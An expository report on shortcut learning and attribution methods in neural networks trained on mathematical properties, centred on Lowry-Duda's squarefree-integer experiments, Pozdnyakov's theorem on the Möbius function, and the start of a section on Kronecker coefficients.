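# Do neural networks learn simple shortcuts for hard mathematical properties, and how can an attribution finding be tested?

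## Shortcuts, attribution and probing: what each term means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Mathematicians have trained networks to predict properties of mathematical objects, such as the rank of an elliptic curve or whether an integer is squarefree (divisible by no square larger than 1). Several of these properties are slow to compute by any known method, but networks predict some of them well. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, turned such predictions into a research method. They train a network to predict one quantity from others, find out which of those others its predictions depend on, and use the result as a hint towards a theorem.

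The hint is only as reliable as the account of how the network works, and a high score is poor evidence for that account. Training can produce a genuine algorithm, a rule of thumb based on one or two easy quantities, or something close to a lookup table. Telling these apart requires some terms from machine learning and a few from complexity theory.

### Training a classifier

Supervised training uses a large set of inputs x, each paired with its correct answer y. In a classifier, y is one of a fixed list of classes, such as "squarefree" and "not squarefree". The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how far these probabilities are from the correct answer. Training makes many small changes to the network's weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples. The layers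 between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer computes for a particular input are its activations.

Davies and colleagues illustrate the set-up with convex polyhedra. The network receives each solid's number of vertices, number of edges, volume and surface area, and must predict its number of faces. By Euler's formula, faces = edges − vertices + 2, so the predictions of a network that had learned the formula would not depend on volume or surface area. In research, where the formula is not known in advance, accuracy above chance suggests that some relationship exists, and researchers must then find out what it is.

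Researchers measure accuracy on a test set of pairs held back from training. Accuracy alone can mislead when one class is rare. If 90 percent of examples are negative, a network that always answers "no" is right 90 percent of the time. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. It also helps to compare the network with a baseline, a simple predictor that uses only a named feature or rule.

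### Why a sample is easier than every input

Computer scientists usually measure a problem's difficulty by the worst case, the longest time an algorithm needs on any input up to size n. If that time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and counts as efficient. In this report, "hard" loosely means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the problem. A problem is undecidable when no algorithm, however slow, gives the right answer on every input.

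A predictor faces a much milder demand, since it need only be right on most of the inputs that someone happens to draw. How much milder is clear from Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, an introduction to a theory that ignores a vanishing fraction of awkward inputs. One of their examples is the Post Correspondence Problem. The input is a list of n pairs of words (u₁, v₁), …, (uₙ, vₙ), and the question is whether some sequence of indices, with repeats allowed, spells out the same string from the u's as from the v's. The problem is undecidable. Yet any solution has to begin with a pair in which one word is a prefix of the other, so if no pair on the list is like that, the answer is "no". With words of up to n letters from an alphabet of k letters, this test leaves open at most a fraction

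2n(n + 1) / (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ)

of all inputs. For two letters and n = 20 that is about 0.04 percent. A network trained on random instances could therefore score above 99.9 percent with the prefix test, or for that matter with a constant "no", and its score would have no bearing on the part of the problem that makes it undecidable.

The training labels create a second gap, because labeling instances of a hard problem can take a lot of computation. Researchers often use a fast generator that produces instances together with their answers. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that this changes the task for a large class of problems. A record of the generator's random choices is a short proof that the label is right, since anyone can rerun the generator with those choices and check. If a fast generator could produce every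 instance of an NP-hard problem (one at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have short checkable proofs), the problem's "no" answers would have short proofs too. Complexity theorists believe that in general they do not (the assumption NP ≠ coNP). If they are right, every fast generator leaves some instances out, and the instances it does produce make up an easier problem.

They also ran an experiment on an NP-complete problem about databases, which is to decide whether one query returns, on every possible database, only results that another query also returns. They labelled a small seed set with a theorem prover, then turned each seed into 99 more examples using rewrites that preserve the label. Their network reached 94.2 percent accuracy on 500,000 fresh examples from the same procedure. Its accuracy was lower on the complete set of 537 million pairs of two-clause queries,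 even though a constant "no" scores over 90 percent there, and lower still on a balanced set of larger queries that the prover had labelled one by one. The theorem does not cover every property that mathematicians have tried on networks. For instance, nobody has shown that recognising squarefree integers is NP-hard. But the experiment is worrying even without NP-hardness, because test accuracy can mislead whenever the test set comes from the same generator as the training set.

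### What a successful network may be doing

A network with a high score may be carrying out an algorithm that computes the property. If so, it should remain correct on inputs from a different distribution, within the size limits its architecture imposes.

A network may instead rely on a few summary features, which are easily computed quantities that reduce the input to one or a few numbers. Examples are the last digit of an integer and the number of crossings in a drawing of a knot. Some summary features are also invariants, meaning that they stay the same for all equivalent descriptions of an object. A link between an invariant and the property may be provable as a theorem.

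A network's success may also come from the dataset. The same object can appear in both the training and test sets, perhaps in a different notation, so the network can succeed by memorizing it. The sampling may also give one class a feature that distinguishes it from the other. Yehuda and colleagues give the trivial case in which all positive instances are shorter than the negative ones. Several of these explanations often apply at once, and a biased sample often explains why a summary feature works as well as it does.

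A shortcut is a rule that predicts the property well on the data used but does not compute it, and that fails when the data change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used "shortcut learning" to unite problems that had older names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. They classify decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitting rules work on the training data but fail on new data from the same source. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data from a different source, where only the intended solution still works.

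Their toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the experimenters moved the shapes. It had learned position, and nothing in the training data favoured shape over position. In *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient, some of the same researchers warn against the "same strategy assumption", which is to infer from human-like performance that a network uses a human-like method. The same mistake in mathematics would be to conclude that a network factorises integers because it is good at telling which ones are squarefree. Geirhos and colleagues remark that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise. A mathematical property, however,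 has an exact definition, so a researcher can draw inputs from anywhere and, given enough computing time, know the right answer.

*Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) gives a clear example of a shortcut. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers is not hard to compute, which makes it easy to see what a network does instead. Charton trained small transformers, networks that process sequences of symbols, to predict the GCD of pairs of integers up to a million. With numbers written in base 10, the model was right on 84.7 percent of random pairs. But two random integers have GCD k with probability 6/(π²k²), so about 61 percent of pairs have GCD 1 and large values are rare. On a second test set, in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common, the model got only 13 of the 100 values right. All 13 are products of 2s and 5s (counting 1), and the final digits of a decimal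 number show whether it is divisible by them.

### Saliency, probes, ablation and patching

Researchers use "mechanism" to mean the steps a network actually takes to turn an input into an answer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace the word to the philosophy of science, where a mechanism consists of parts, their operations and their organisation. A correlate is a feature that varies with the network's answer, whether or not the network uses it. Most of the work of explaining a network is getting from correlates to a mechanism. Some tools only observe the network, while others also intervene in it.

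Attribution is the general name for methods that score how much each input or internal part contributes to an answer. The simplest is saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to image classifiers. They start from a linear score, S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the size of wᵢ plainly measures the importance of xᵢ. A deep network is not linear, but near any given input x⁰ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives:

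saliency of feature i at x⁰ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|, evaluated at x⁰.

To rank features over a whole dataset, Davies and colleagues take the absolute derivative of the loss with respect to each feature and average it over the examples. The derivative depends on the feature's units, so features need a common scale before they can be compared. It also measures only local sensitivity, so if the output jumps at a threshold and is flat elsewhere, a feature that determines the output can have zero saliency at almost every input.

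A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. If h is the vector of activations in some layer, a linear probe computes

q̂ = g(Wh + b),

where q̂ is the estimate of the quantity, W and b are the probe's own weights, and g is either the identity (for a number) or a function that produces class probabilities. Success means that the quantity is present in that layer in a form that a linear function can extract. It does not mean that anything further on depends on it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

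Ablation removes or neutralises an input or an internal part. Let M be a single number that summarises the output, such as the logit of the correct class, and let S now stand for the part in question. Then

effect of S on input x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S set to a reference value).

The reference value is often zero or the average of that activation over many inputs. A more selective version removes one piece of information and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. If a linear probe uses direction w to predict a quantity from the layer's activation vector h, replacing h by h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w removes exactly the component that the probe uses. A drop in performance afterwards is evidence that the network was using the information. If performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note.

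In activation patching the replacement value comes from a run on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The clean run takes an input such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations. The corrupted run takes a matching input with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that one component receives its stored clean activation. The measure M might be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised patching effect is

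(M patched − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted).

If M is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the component alone restored the clean result, and 0 means that it made no difference. The effect can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots the clean result, or fall below 0 if the patch moves M further from it. The ratio becomes unstable when M hardly differs between the clean and corrupted runs. The effect also depends on how the input is corrupted. In one experiment on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda found peaks two to five times as high when they corrupted the input with random noise as when they swapped in a comparable name. They suspect that noise puts the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

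The direction of patching also affects what a result means. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes patching clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, from patching corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring one of them in a corrupted run brings the answer back, while corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing. If the answer needs both, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, while corrupting either one prevents it.

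### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Reports of what a network "has learned" tend to slide between four statements, each of which calls for its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains the information | A model with access only to the chosen features predicts the property | Whether the original network relies on those features |
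| The hidden layer contains it | A probe reads it from the activations | Whether later layers make use of it |
| The network uses it | Ablation and patching; saliency, for small changes near one input | What else contributes, and whether the same holds on other inputs |
| The account reproduces the network's answers, errors included | The stated rule predicts the network's outputs on fresh inputs | Whether the network reaches those outputs by the same steps |

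An input that fully specifies an object trivially contains the information needed to determine its properties. For example, the digits of an integer determine whether it is squarefree. Saying that the input contains the information is therefore useful only when it refers to a restricted set of features. The natural test is to train a new model on those features alone, as Davies and colleagues did with the features that saliency had ranked highest. If the new model predicts the property well, the features contain information about it, but the first network could still have been using something else.

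If a hidden layer preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe can compute almost anything from it, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network did the computation. Researchers prefer linear probes for this reason. Published tests have also found other ways that both probes and saliency can mislead.

Errors matter in the last row because correct answers do little to distinguish between accounts of what a network computes. If a network is right 99 percent of the time, the account "it computes the property" matches 99 percent of its outputs but explains none of its mistakes. Charton gives a much better account for the GCD. The model's output depends only on the true GCD, and is the largest divisor of that GCD among the values the model has learned. The base-10 model outputs 5 when the true GCD is 15, and 1 when it is 7. The output is the same for 99.9 percent of the pairs that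 share a GCD, so the rule accounts for nearly all of the model's outputs, including the wrong ones.

Charton established this from the network's inputs and outputs alone. Given the rule, a good guess is that the model compares the last digits of the two numbers, but confirming this would require intervening on the model's internal computations. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical behaviour can carry out radically different computations.

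### A duplicated feature

A small example shows that the claims are distinct. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are equal on all the training data. The task is to predict their common value, and three models do this perfectly.

| Model's output | At (3, 3) | Saliency | At (3, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| x₂ | 3 | (0, 1) | −3 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

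No test on data like the original can distinguish the models, yet a reader of the saliencies would conclude that only x₁ matters, or only x₂, or both equally, depending on the model. Each saliency correctly describes how its model would respond if one feature changed while the other stayed fixed, which never happens in the data. In the data, both features rise together, and a model's response to that change is the sum of its two saliencies, which is 1 for every model.

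For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained by gradient descent, the starting weights determine exactly which model training produces. Because the two features are always equal, the loss has the same derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference d = w₁ − w₂ stays constant. Training drives their sum to 1, so the weights end at (1 + d)/2 and (1 − d)/2. Starting weights of (0, 0) give saliencies of (0.5, 0.5), and starting weights of (0.8, −0.2) give (1, 0). The attribution here reflects the initial weights and doesn't show which feature matters to the property.

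Of the other tools, only interventions distinguish the three models. Retraining on x₂ alone succeeds whichever model one began with, because both features contain the answer. A probe for x₂ in the hidden layer of the model that outputs x₁ also succeeds on the training data, although that model doesn't use x₂, because the probe decodes x₁. For an intervention, if (3, 3) is the clean input and (5, 5) the corrupted one, patching the clean value of x₂ into the corrupted input gives (5, 3). The models then output 5, 3 and 4, and the normalised patching effects are 0, 1 and 0.5. Setting x₂ to −x₁ separates the models more clearly, as the last column of the table shows. Both interventions work because they create an input on which the features differ.

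Whether such an input has any mathematical meaning depends on why the features agreed. If a theorem forces x₂ = x₁, no mathematical object corresponds to (3, −3). The three models then give the same answer on every object, and the difference between them is a fact about the networks with no mathematical consequence. If the features agreed only because of how someone drew the sample, some real objects have x₂ ≠ x₁, and at most one of the three models will be right about them.

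## Squarefree integers: a network that looks for small prime factors

The number 30 = 2 · 3 · 5 is squarefree and 12 is not, because 4 divides it. The Möbius function μ(n) carries slightly more information than squarefreeness. It is 0 if n is not squarefree and (−1)ᵏ if n is a product of k different primes, so μ(30) = −1 and μ(6) = 1 (μ(1) = 1). Its square, μ²(n), is 1 if n is squarefree and 0 otherwise.

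For a given prime p, one integer in p² is a multiple of p², so the fraction that are not is 1 − 1/p². Multiplying these fractions over all primes gives the proportion of integers that are squarefree, which is 6/π², or about 60.79 percent. A program that always answers "squarefree" is therefore right that often, and this is the baseline for any network.

### How hard is the property?

The obvious way to compute either function is to factor n. Polynomials over a finite field have a shortcut that avoids factoring. Such a polynomial is squarefree exactly when it has no factor in common with its derivative, which Euclid's algorithm checks quickly. Integers have no derivative that can be used this way. Booker, Hiary and Keating (2013), in *Detecting squarefree numbers*, call it a long-standing question whether a comparably simple test exists for integers.

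Testing whether N is squarefree can take somewhat less work than factoring it completely. If N has no prime factor up to its cube root, it has at most two prime factors, so it is squarefree unless it is a perfect square. It is therefore enough to find the prime factors up to N^(1/3), which a known method does in roughly N^(1/6) steps. The guarantee for complete factoring is worse. For a method that uses no randomness, the bound in *Improved deterministic integer factorization by quadratic-image sieving* (2026) is still only slightly below N^(1/5). Both bounds are proven worst cases, and the factoring methods people use in practice are much faster than either. Booker and colleagues concede that for numbers of up to about 70 digits, it is always better just to try to factor.

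They also found a way to certify that a number is squarefree with little or no knowledge of its factors. An odd number, with a suitable sign, can be written as d = Δℓ², where Δ is squarefree. The quadratic character of d is a function whose values are easy to compute and depend almost entirely on Δ. Enough of these values give a lower bound on the size of Δ. If the bound is close to the size of d, then ℓ must be small, and a direct search can rule out the remaining candidates. The method assumed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis (GRH), a statement about the zeros of functions that describe how primes are spread among remainders, which is now a theorem. Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, on 20 November 2026, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the computer-checked version passed every check.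 The certificates therefore no longer depend on a conjecture. The running-time estimate still does, because it relies on a heuristic model of gaps between zeros, and even by that estimate the method is slower than factoring.

Nobody has proved that testing whether an integer is squarefree is as hard as factoring, so it could turn out to be easier than factoring. There is such a proof for the similar-looking question of whether an integer is abundant (smaller than the sum of its proper divisors). Shunia (2026), in *Deterministic integer factorization from abundance decisions*, shows that a fast test for abundance would give a fast factoring algorithm, provided the test can be applied to other integers built from the one to be factored.

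Number theorists have a stronger conjecture for the Möbius function μ, that no efficiently computable function correlates with it. Kalai, Kumar and Volk (2026) point out in *Möbius-Pseudorandomness for Algebraic Circuits* that this implies more than the absence of a fast factoring algorithm. Such an algorithm would compute μ itself, which would contradict the conjecture. Peter Sarnak, who raised the question, expected the conjecture to fail because he believes that fast factoring algorithms exist. Mathematicians have proved it only for restricted kinds of computation, such as circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers.

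So the problem's hardness is a belief based on experience, and events in 2026 tested it a little. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring a 270-digit challenge number with Claude in September. Rumours circulated in late November that an AI company had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. On 30 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the breakthrough behind the talk was a quantum attack on lattice problems, which are a different family from factoring, and that he had no specific information about the other rumours.

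The integers in the experiments below are still easy to test. They go up to 10¹³, whose cube root is about 21,544, so trial division by some 2,400 primes and one check for a perfect square are enough to determine whether any of them is squarefree. Correct labels are therefore easy to compute, without the special generators that can distort a dataset.

### Hiding the squares

A network that receives n in the ordinary way can reach about 97 percent accuracy simply by learning to recognise multiples of 4, 9 and 25 and labelling everything else "squarefree". The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg has made this observation in talks. *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) paraphrases him as saying that more training would bring accuracy close to 100 percent with almost no understanding.

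Lowry-Duda therefore chose an encoding that does not directly show square factors. The network receives the residues of n, which are its remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. For example, 25 becomes 1 modulo 2, 1 modulo 3, 0 modulo 5, and so on up to 25 modulo 541. A zero shows that a prime divides n, but not whether its square does. Both 4 and 6 are 0 modulo 2, but only 6 is squarefree. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the 100 residues together determine every integer up to about 10²¹⁹, but the only apparent way to tell whether 4 divides n is to reconstruct n from all of them.

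The network was a transformer with four layers and about ten million weights. Lowry-Duda drew two million integers at random between 2 and 10¹³, trained the network on 1.8 million of them and kept the rest for testing. After 200,000 training examples, it predicted μ² with 70.64 percent accuracy, compared with the baseline of 60.79 percent, and much longer training did not improve the result. A second network, trained to predict μ itself, reached 50.98 percent, compared with 39.2 percent for always answering 0. All of its advantage came from identifying integers with a square factor. Its choice between +1 and −1 followed no consistent pattern, and when Lowry-Duda restricted the data to squarefree integers, leaving only the sign to predict, accuracy was no better than chance.

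### Five failures and a success

The natural guess was that the network had learned part of the Chinese Remainder Theorem and was recovering information about n itself. Lowry-Duda tested this by training new transformers on five tasks that such a skill should make possible.

| Residues in the input | Quantity to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 primes | n itself | Complete failure |
| First 100 primes | Whether n lies in the lower half of the range | Chance |
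| First 100 primes | n modulo 4 | Poor |
| First 100 primes except 3 | n modulo 3 | Chance |
| Second 100 primes (547 to 1223) | μ²(n) | Chance |

These failures are weaker evidence than they look. Lowry-Duda calls a small transformer a "one-sided" oracle because success shows that the input contains useful information, while failure may only mean too little data or too small a network. The failures also come from freshly trained networks, not the original one. For n modulo 4, though, the original network's score gives an independent check. A network that recovered n modulo 4 could reject every multiple of 4, accept the rest, and be right 85.8 percent of the time, but the original network scored 15 points lower.

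Since the large primes seemed useless, Lowry-Duda next trained a transformer on just two residues, n modulo 2 and n modulo 3, and it reached 70.1 percent accuracy. Nearly all of the original result was therefore available from n modulo 6, a fact about integers that can be proved without any network.

### Why parity predicts squarefreeness

Every even squarefree number is 2m for some odd squarefree m. The even squarefree numbers up to X therefore match the odd ones up to X/2, and there are half as many of them as there are odd ones up to X. (Lowry-Duda derives the same ratio from generating functions.) So two thirds of squarefree numbers are odd and one third are even. Since half of all integers are even,

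P(squarefree | even) = (1/3 · 6/π²) / (1/2) ≈ 0.405

P(squarefree | odd) = (2/3 · 6/π²) / (1/2) ≈ 0.811.

The best rule that uses parity alone is to answer "squarefree" for odd n and "not squarefree" for even n. It is right with probability ½ · 0.811 + ½ · 0.595, which is 70.26 percent.

The argument extends to any list of primes. Let p run over the primes on the list that divide n, and q over those that don't. Then

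P(squarefree | divisibility pattern) = (6/π²) · ∏ p/(p + 1) · ∏ q²/(q² − 1).

The paper's formula has 1/(p + 1) where it should have p/(p + 1). This must be a mistake, because for p = 2 the printed formula gives 0.203, but the paper's own value is 0.405.

The formula is easier to read as a product of factors for individual primes. One in every p multiples of p is also a multiple of p², so each listed prime that divides n contributes a factor of 1 − 1/p. A listed prime that doesn't divide n contributes no factor. Each prime r that is not on the list contributes 1 − 1/r², because we don't know whether it divides n. For an even n, the prime 2 contributes ½ and every other factor is below 1, so n is more likely than not to have a square factor, and adding primes to the list never changes the best answer.

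For odd n, the best guess changes only when several small primes divide n. With 3, 5 and 7, the product is 2/3 · 4/5 · 6/7, about 0.457, so "not squarefree" is the better guess for odd multiples of 105. Such numbers are rare, and the odds in each case are close to even. Lowry-Duda computes that the best rule using divisibility by the first 25 primes is right 70.34 percent of the time, so the 24 odd primes together add less than 0.1 percentage points to the accuracy of using parity alone.

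The same formula explains the failure with the second hundred primes, which Lowry-Duda had found surprising. An integer below 10¹³ has at most four prime factors of 547 or more, and each lowers the probability of squarefreeness by less than 0.2 percent, so the probability stays close to 0.608 and well above one half. The best guess is therefore always "squarefree", and a network given only these divisibilities can't do better than that constant guess.

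It also accounts for the Möbius score. The Möbius function has three possible values, and the squarefree cases split evenly between +1 and −1, so 0 is the best guess for odd multiples of 3 as well as for even numbers. Answering 0 whenever 2 or 3 divides n, and +1 otherwise, is right 51.5 percent of the time, slightly above the network's 50.98 percent.

### The same accuracy from a different rule

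The parity rule, which checks whether n is even, does not fit the network's results when the two classes are counted separately. Its overall score is close, at 70.26 percent against the network's 70.64, and chance can easily produce that gap in the 20,000 test integers for which Lowry-Duda gives counts. Lowry-Duda doesn't make the comparison by class, so the figures below are new calculations from the paper's counts for the network and the densities above for the two rules.

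| | Accuracy | Integers with a square factor recognised | Squarefree integers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity rule | 70.26% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| "Not squarefree" only if n is even and has an odd prime factor below 100 | 70.24% | 60.5% | 76.5% |
| Lowry-Duda's network | 70.64% | 59.4% | 77.9% |

The network correctly classified 4,654 of the 7,836 integers with a square factor. The parity rule would have got about 5,940 of them right, and sampling error can't explain a shortfall of that size. But the network also correctly classified 9,473 of the 12,164 squarefree integers, about 1,360 more than the rule would have. It labelled 37 percent of all the integers "not squarefree", while the parity rule gives that label to half, so the two must disagree on at least 13 percent of them.

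They can disagree so often and still score alike because, for a large group of integers, either answer is right about half the time. These are the even numbers with no odd prime factor below 100, which make up about 24 percent of even numbers and 12 percent of all integers. Whether such a number is squarefree depends almost entirely on whether 4 divides it, and about half of them are divisible by 4. The exact probability of squarefreeness is 0.499. Switching the answer for the whole group lowers accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, but it moves the recognition rates by 10 to 15 points. The rule in the middle row of the table makes this switch, and both of its recognition rates are close to the network's.

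This doesn't establish that the network follows the middle rule. The rates differ by about a percentage point, the cutoff at 100 is arbitrary, and other rules would also fit. The network might compute a rough probability for each integer, so that small errors could change its answer when the true value is near one half. Training would do little to correct those errors, since the loss is almost the same at 0.49 as at 0.51. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the network's answer for each integer, and the paper gives only totals.

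The evidence supports Lowry-Duda's broader claim that the network exploits the differences in probability that come with divisibility by small primes. This is enough to explain all the known features of the results. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from retraining on fewer inputs and from matching scores. Lowry-Duda considered switching to an architecture better suited to saliency, but found it quicker to train many small transformers and test one hypothesis after another.

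An easy direct intervention would be to change the residue modulo 2 from 0 to 1 and leave the other 99 residues unchanged. The altered input would still represent an integer, n plus the product of the 99 odd primes, although that integer has more than 200 digits and lies far outside the training range. If the network uses parity, many of its answers should switch to "squarefree".

### How the encoding shapes the shortcut

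Lowry-Duda's work builds on Charton's and uses his code. The divisors that Charton's GCD networks found depended on the base he wrote the numbers in. Lowry-Duda compares giving a network residues modulo 100 primes to giving it several bases at once. A zero residue modulo 7 shows divisibility by 7 as plainly as a final zero in base 7 does. So the shortcut for squarefreeness also depends on the input, with the network using small square factors if it is given n directly and small prime factors if it is given residues.

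A third encoding gives the network the neighbours of n. In *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025) turned each integer into a tree that records the shape of its factorisation without naming the primes, and trained a transformer to continue the sequence of trees. It predicted about 40 percent of the trees correctly, and did equally well on integers between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ after training on the first 10¹¹. It also assigned lower likelihood to sequences with more than three squarefree integers in a row. Such runs are impossible, because one of any four consecutive integers is a multiple of 4. A network could learn this pattern by tracking where the multiples of 4 fall, without being able to tell whether a given large number is squarefree.

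### Why the sign resists learning

No network in Lowry-Duda's experiments learned anything about the sign of μ. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proves that one standard way of training must fail like this once the inputs are large enough.

The theorem concerns fully connected networks of any depth and width. The input is either the residues of n modulo d different primes or the d digits of n in a fixed prime base, and n is uniformly random over the whole range X that the input can describe. Each residue or digit a modulo p becomes a point on a circle, at angle 2πa/p. Training starts from random Gaussian weights. At every step it computes the gradient of the mean squared error over all inputs, shortens it if it is longer than a limit R, adds Gaussian noise of size τ, and moves the weights accordingly. The number of steps T, the limit R and the precision 1/τ may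 each grow like any fixed power of d, but no faster. For residues, the conclusion is that for all positive c and A, once d is large enough,

P(error of trained network ≤ error of the constant 0 − d^(−c)) < d^(−A).

The chance of beating the constant answer 0 by even a small margin shrinks faster than any power of d. For digits in a fixed base, the bound is stronger, of the form exp(−A·d^(1/10)) for some positive A.

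The proof first shows that a method that could learn μ(n) would learn μ(n + s) equally well for every shift s, with n + s reduced modulo X. Shifting n adds a constant to each residue, which rotates the residue's point on its circle. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so training on rotated inputs gives, on average over the random choices, the same network, adjusted for the rotation.

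Next comes the amount of information in a gradient. The target enters the gradient only through its average product with other functions of the input, that is, through correlations. Take any fixed function of unit size and average its squared correlation with μ(n + s) over all shifts. The result is at most

A(μ) = max over θ of |(1/X) Σ μ(n) e^(2πinθ)|²,

where θ runs over the multiples of 1/X. This quantity, which Pozdnyakov calls the alignment, measures how well μ matches a pure wave. A theorem that Harold Davenport proved in 1937 says that it shrinks faster than any power of 1/log X. For most shifts, then, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is far smaller than the noise, and polynomially many steps can't make up for it. By the symmetry, the unshifted μ is no easier than the others. For digits in an odd prime base Pozdnyakov had to prove the corresponding bound, extending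 earlier work by Ben Green and Jean Bourgain on binary digits.

The argument does not apply to squarefreeness because μ² correlates with a simple wave. The average of μ²(n)·(−1)ⁿ is the density of even squarefree numbers minus that of odd ones, which is the parity effect again, and it remains about −0.203 as X grows. Pozdnyakov therefore reads the theorem as consistent with Lowry-Duda's results, in that a network may learn to detect squarefree integers to some extent, but not whether the number of prime factors is odd or even.

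The theorem is consistent with Lowry-Duda's experiments but doesn't cover them. Lowry-Duda used a transformer that learned its own representation of the residues, trained it on batches of examples and drew n from a tiny part of the range that 100 residues can describe. The theorem also doesn't specify how large d must be. Pozdnyakov lists three ways to avoid the theorem's limits: a different encoding of the integers, a method that can detect rotations of the input, or a method outside the classes that the paper treats. Those classes are noisy gradient descent, kernel methods (linear regression on a fixed set of transformed features) with the same symmetry, and algorithms that learn only from approximate correlations with the target. The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer trained on randomly drawn examples, though Pozdnyakov conjectures that such a transformer would fail too.

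Assuming GRH strengthens the result for residues. Pozdnyakov notes that under GRH the sum in the alignment is at most about X^(3/4), whereas Davenport's theorem improves on the trivial bound only by powers of log X. The alignment is then at most about X^(−1/2). A kernel method needs at least about 1/A(μ) examples to learn anything about μ, so it needs at least about √X, which is 10⁵⁰ for 100-digit integers.

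Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic functions and learning theory*, give a bound that sounds even stronger, requiring a number of examples proportional to the size of the range. It applies to any learning algorithm that must succeed on every function in a large class that includes μ, so an algorithm that did well on μ and badly on the rest of the class would not contradict it. Pozdnyakov's symmetry argument makes a statement about μ alone possible, but only for particular training methods.

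Lowry-Duda ends with a challenge to train a model that distinguishes μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1 with better than 51 percent accuracy. The model may use any inputs that a computer can produce from n in time polynomial in the number of digits in n. Lowry-Duda expects that someone can do it.

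## Kronecker coefficients: a simple formula reaches 83 percent, a transformer 99

Kronecker coefficients are whole numbers that arise in the theory of symmetry. Deciding whether one of them is zero is provably NP-hard, whereas nobody has proved that squarefree integers are hard to recognise. Networks still predict well whether a coefficient is zero, and a formula based on a single summary feature gets most cases right.

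Each coefficient depends on three partitions. A partition of n is a way of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers, largest first. The partitions of 4 are (4), (3,1), (2,2), (2,1,1) and (1,1,1,1). The number 12 has 77 partitions, and 20 has 627.

### What the coefficients count

The symmetric group Sₙ consists of the n! ways to rearrange n objects. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement, so that carrying out two rearrangements in turn corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The irreducible representations are the building blocks of all the others, and Sₙ has exactly one for each partition of n. The tensor product of the irreducible representations for partitions λ and μ is also a representation, and it splits into irreducible ones. The Kronecker coefficient g(λ, μ, ν) is the number of times the irreducible representation for ν appears in that split.

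The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. If χ^λ(σ) is the trace of the matrix that the representation for λ assigns to the rearrangement σ, then

g(λ, μ, ν) = (1/n!) Σ χ^λ(σ) χ^μ(σ) χ^ν(σ),

where the sum runs over all n! rearrangements. The formula shows that the order of the three partitions doesn't matter. For n = 3 the traces are:

| Partition | Identity (1 rearrangement) | Swap of two objects (3) | Cycle of all three (2) |
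|---|---|---|---|
| (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,1) | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

So g((2,1), (2,1), (2,1)) = (1·8 + 3·0 + 2·(−1))/6 = 1, while g((2,1), (3), (3)) = (2 + 0 − 2)/6 = 0. Of the 27 ordered triples, 11 have a nonzero coefficient.

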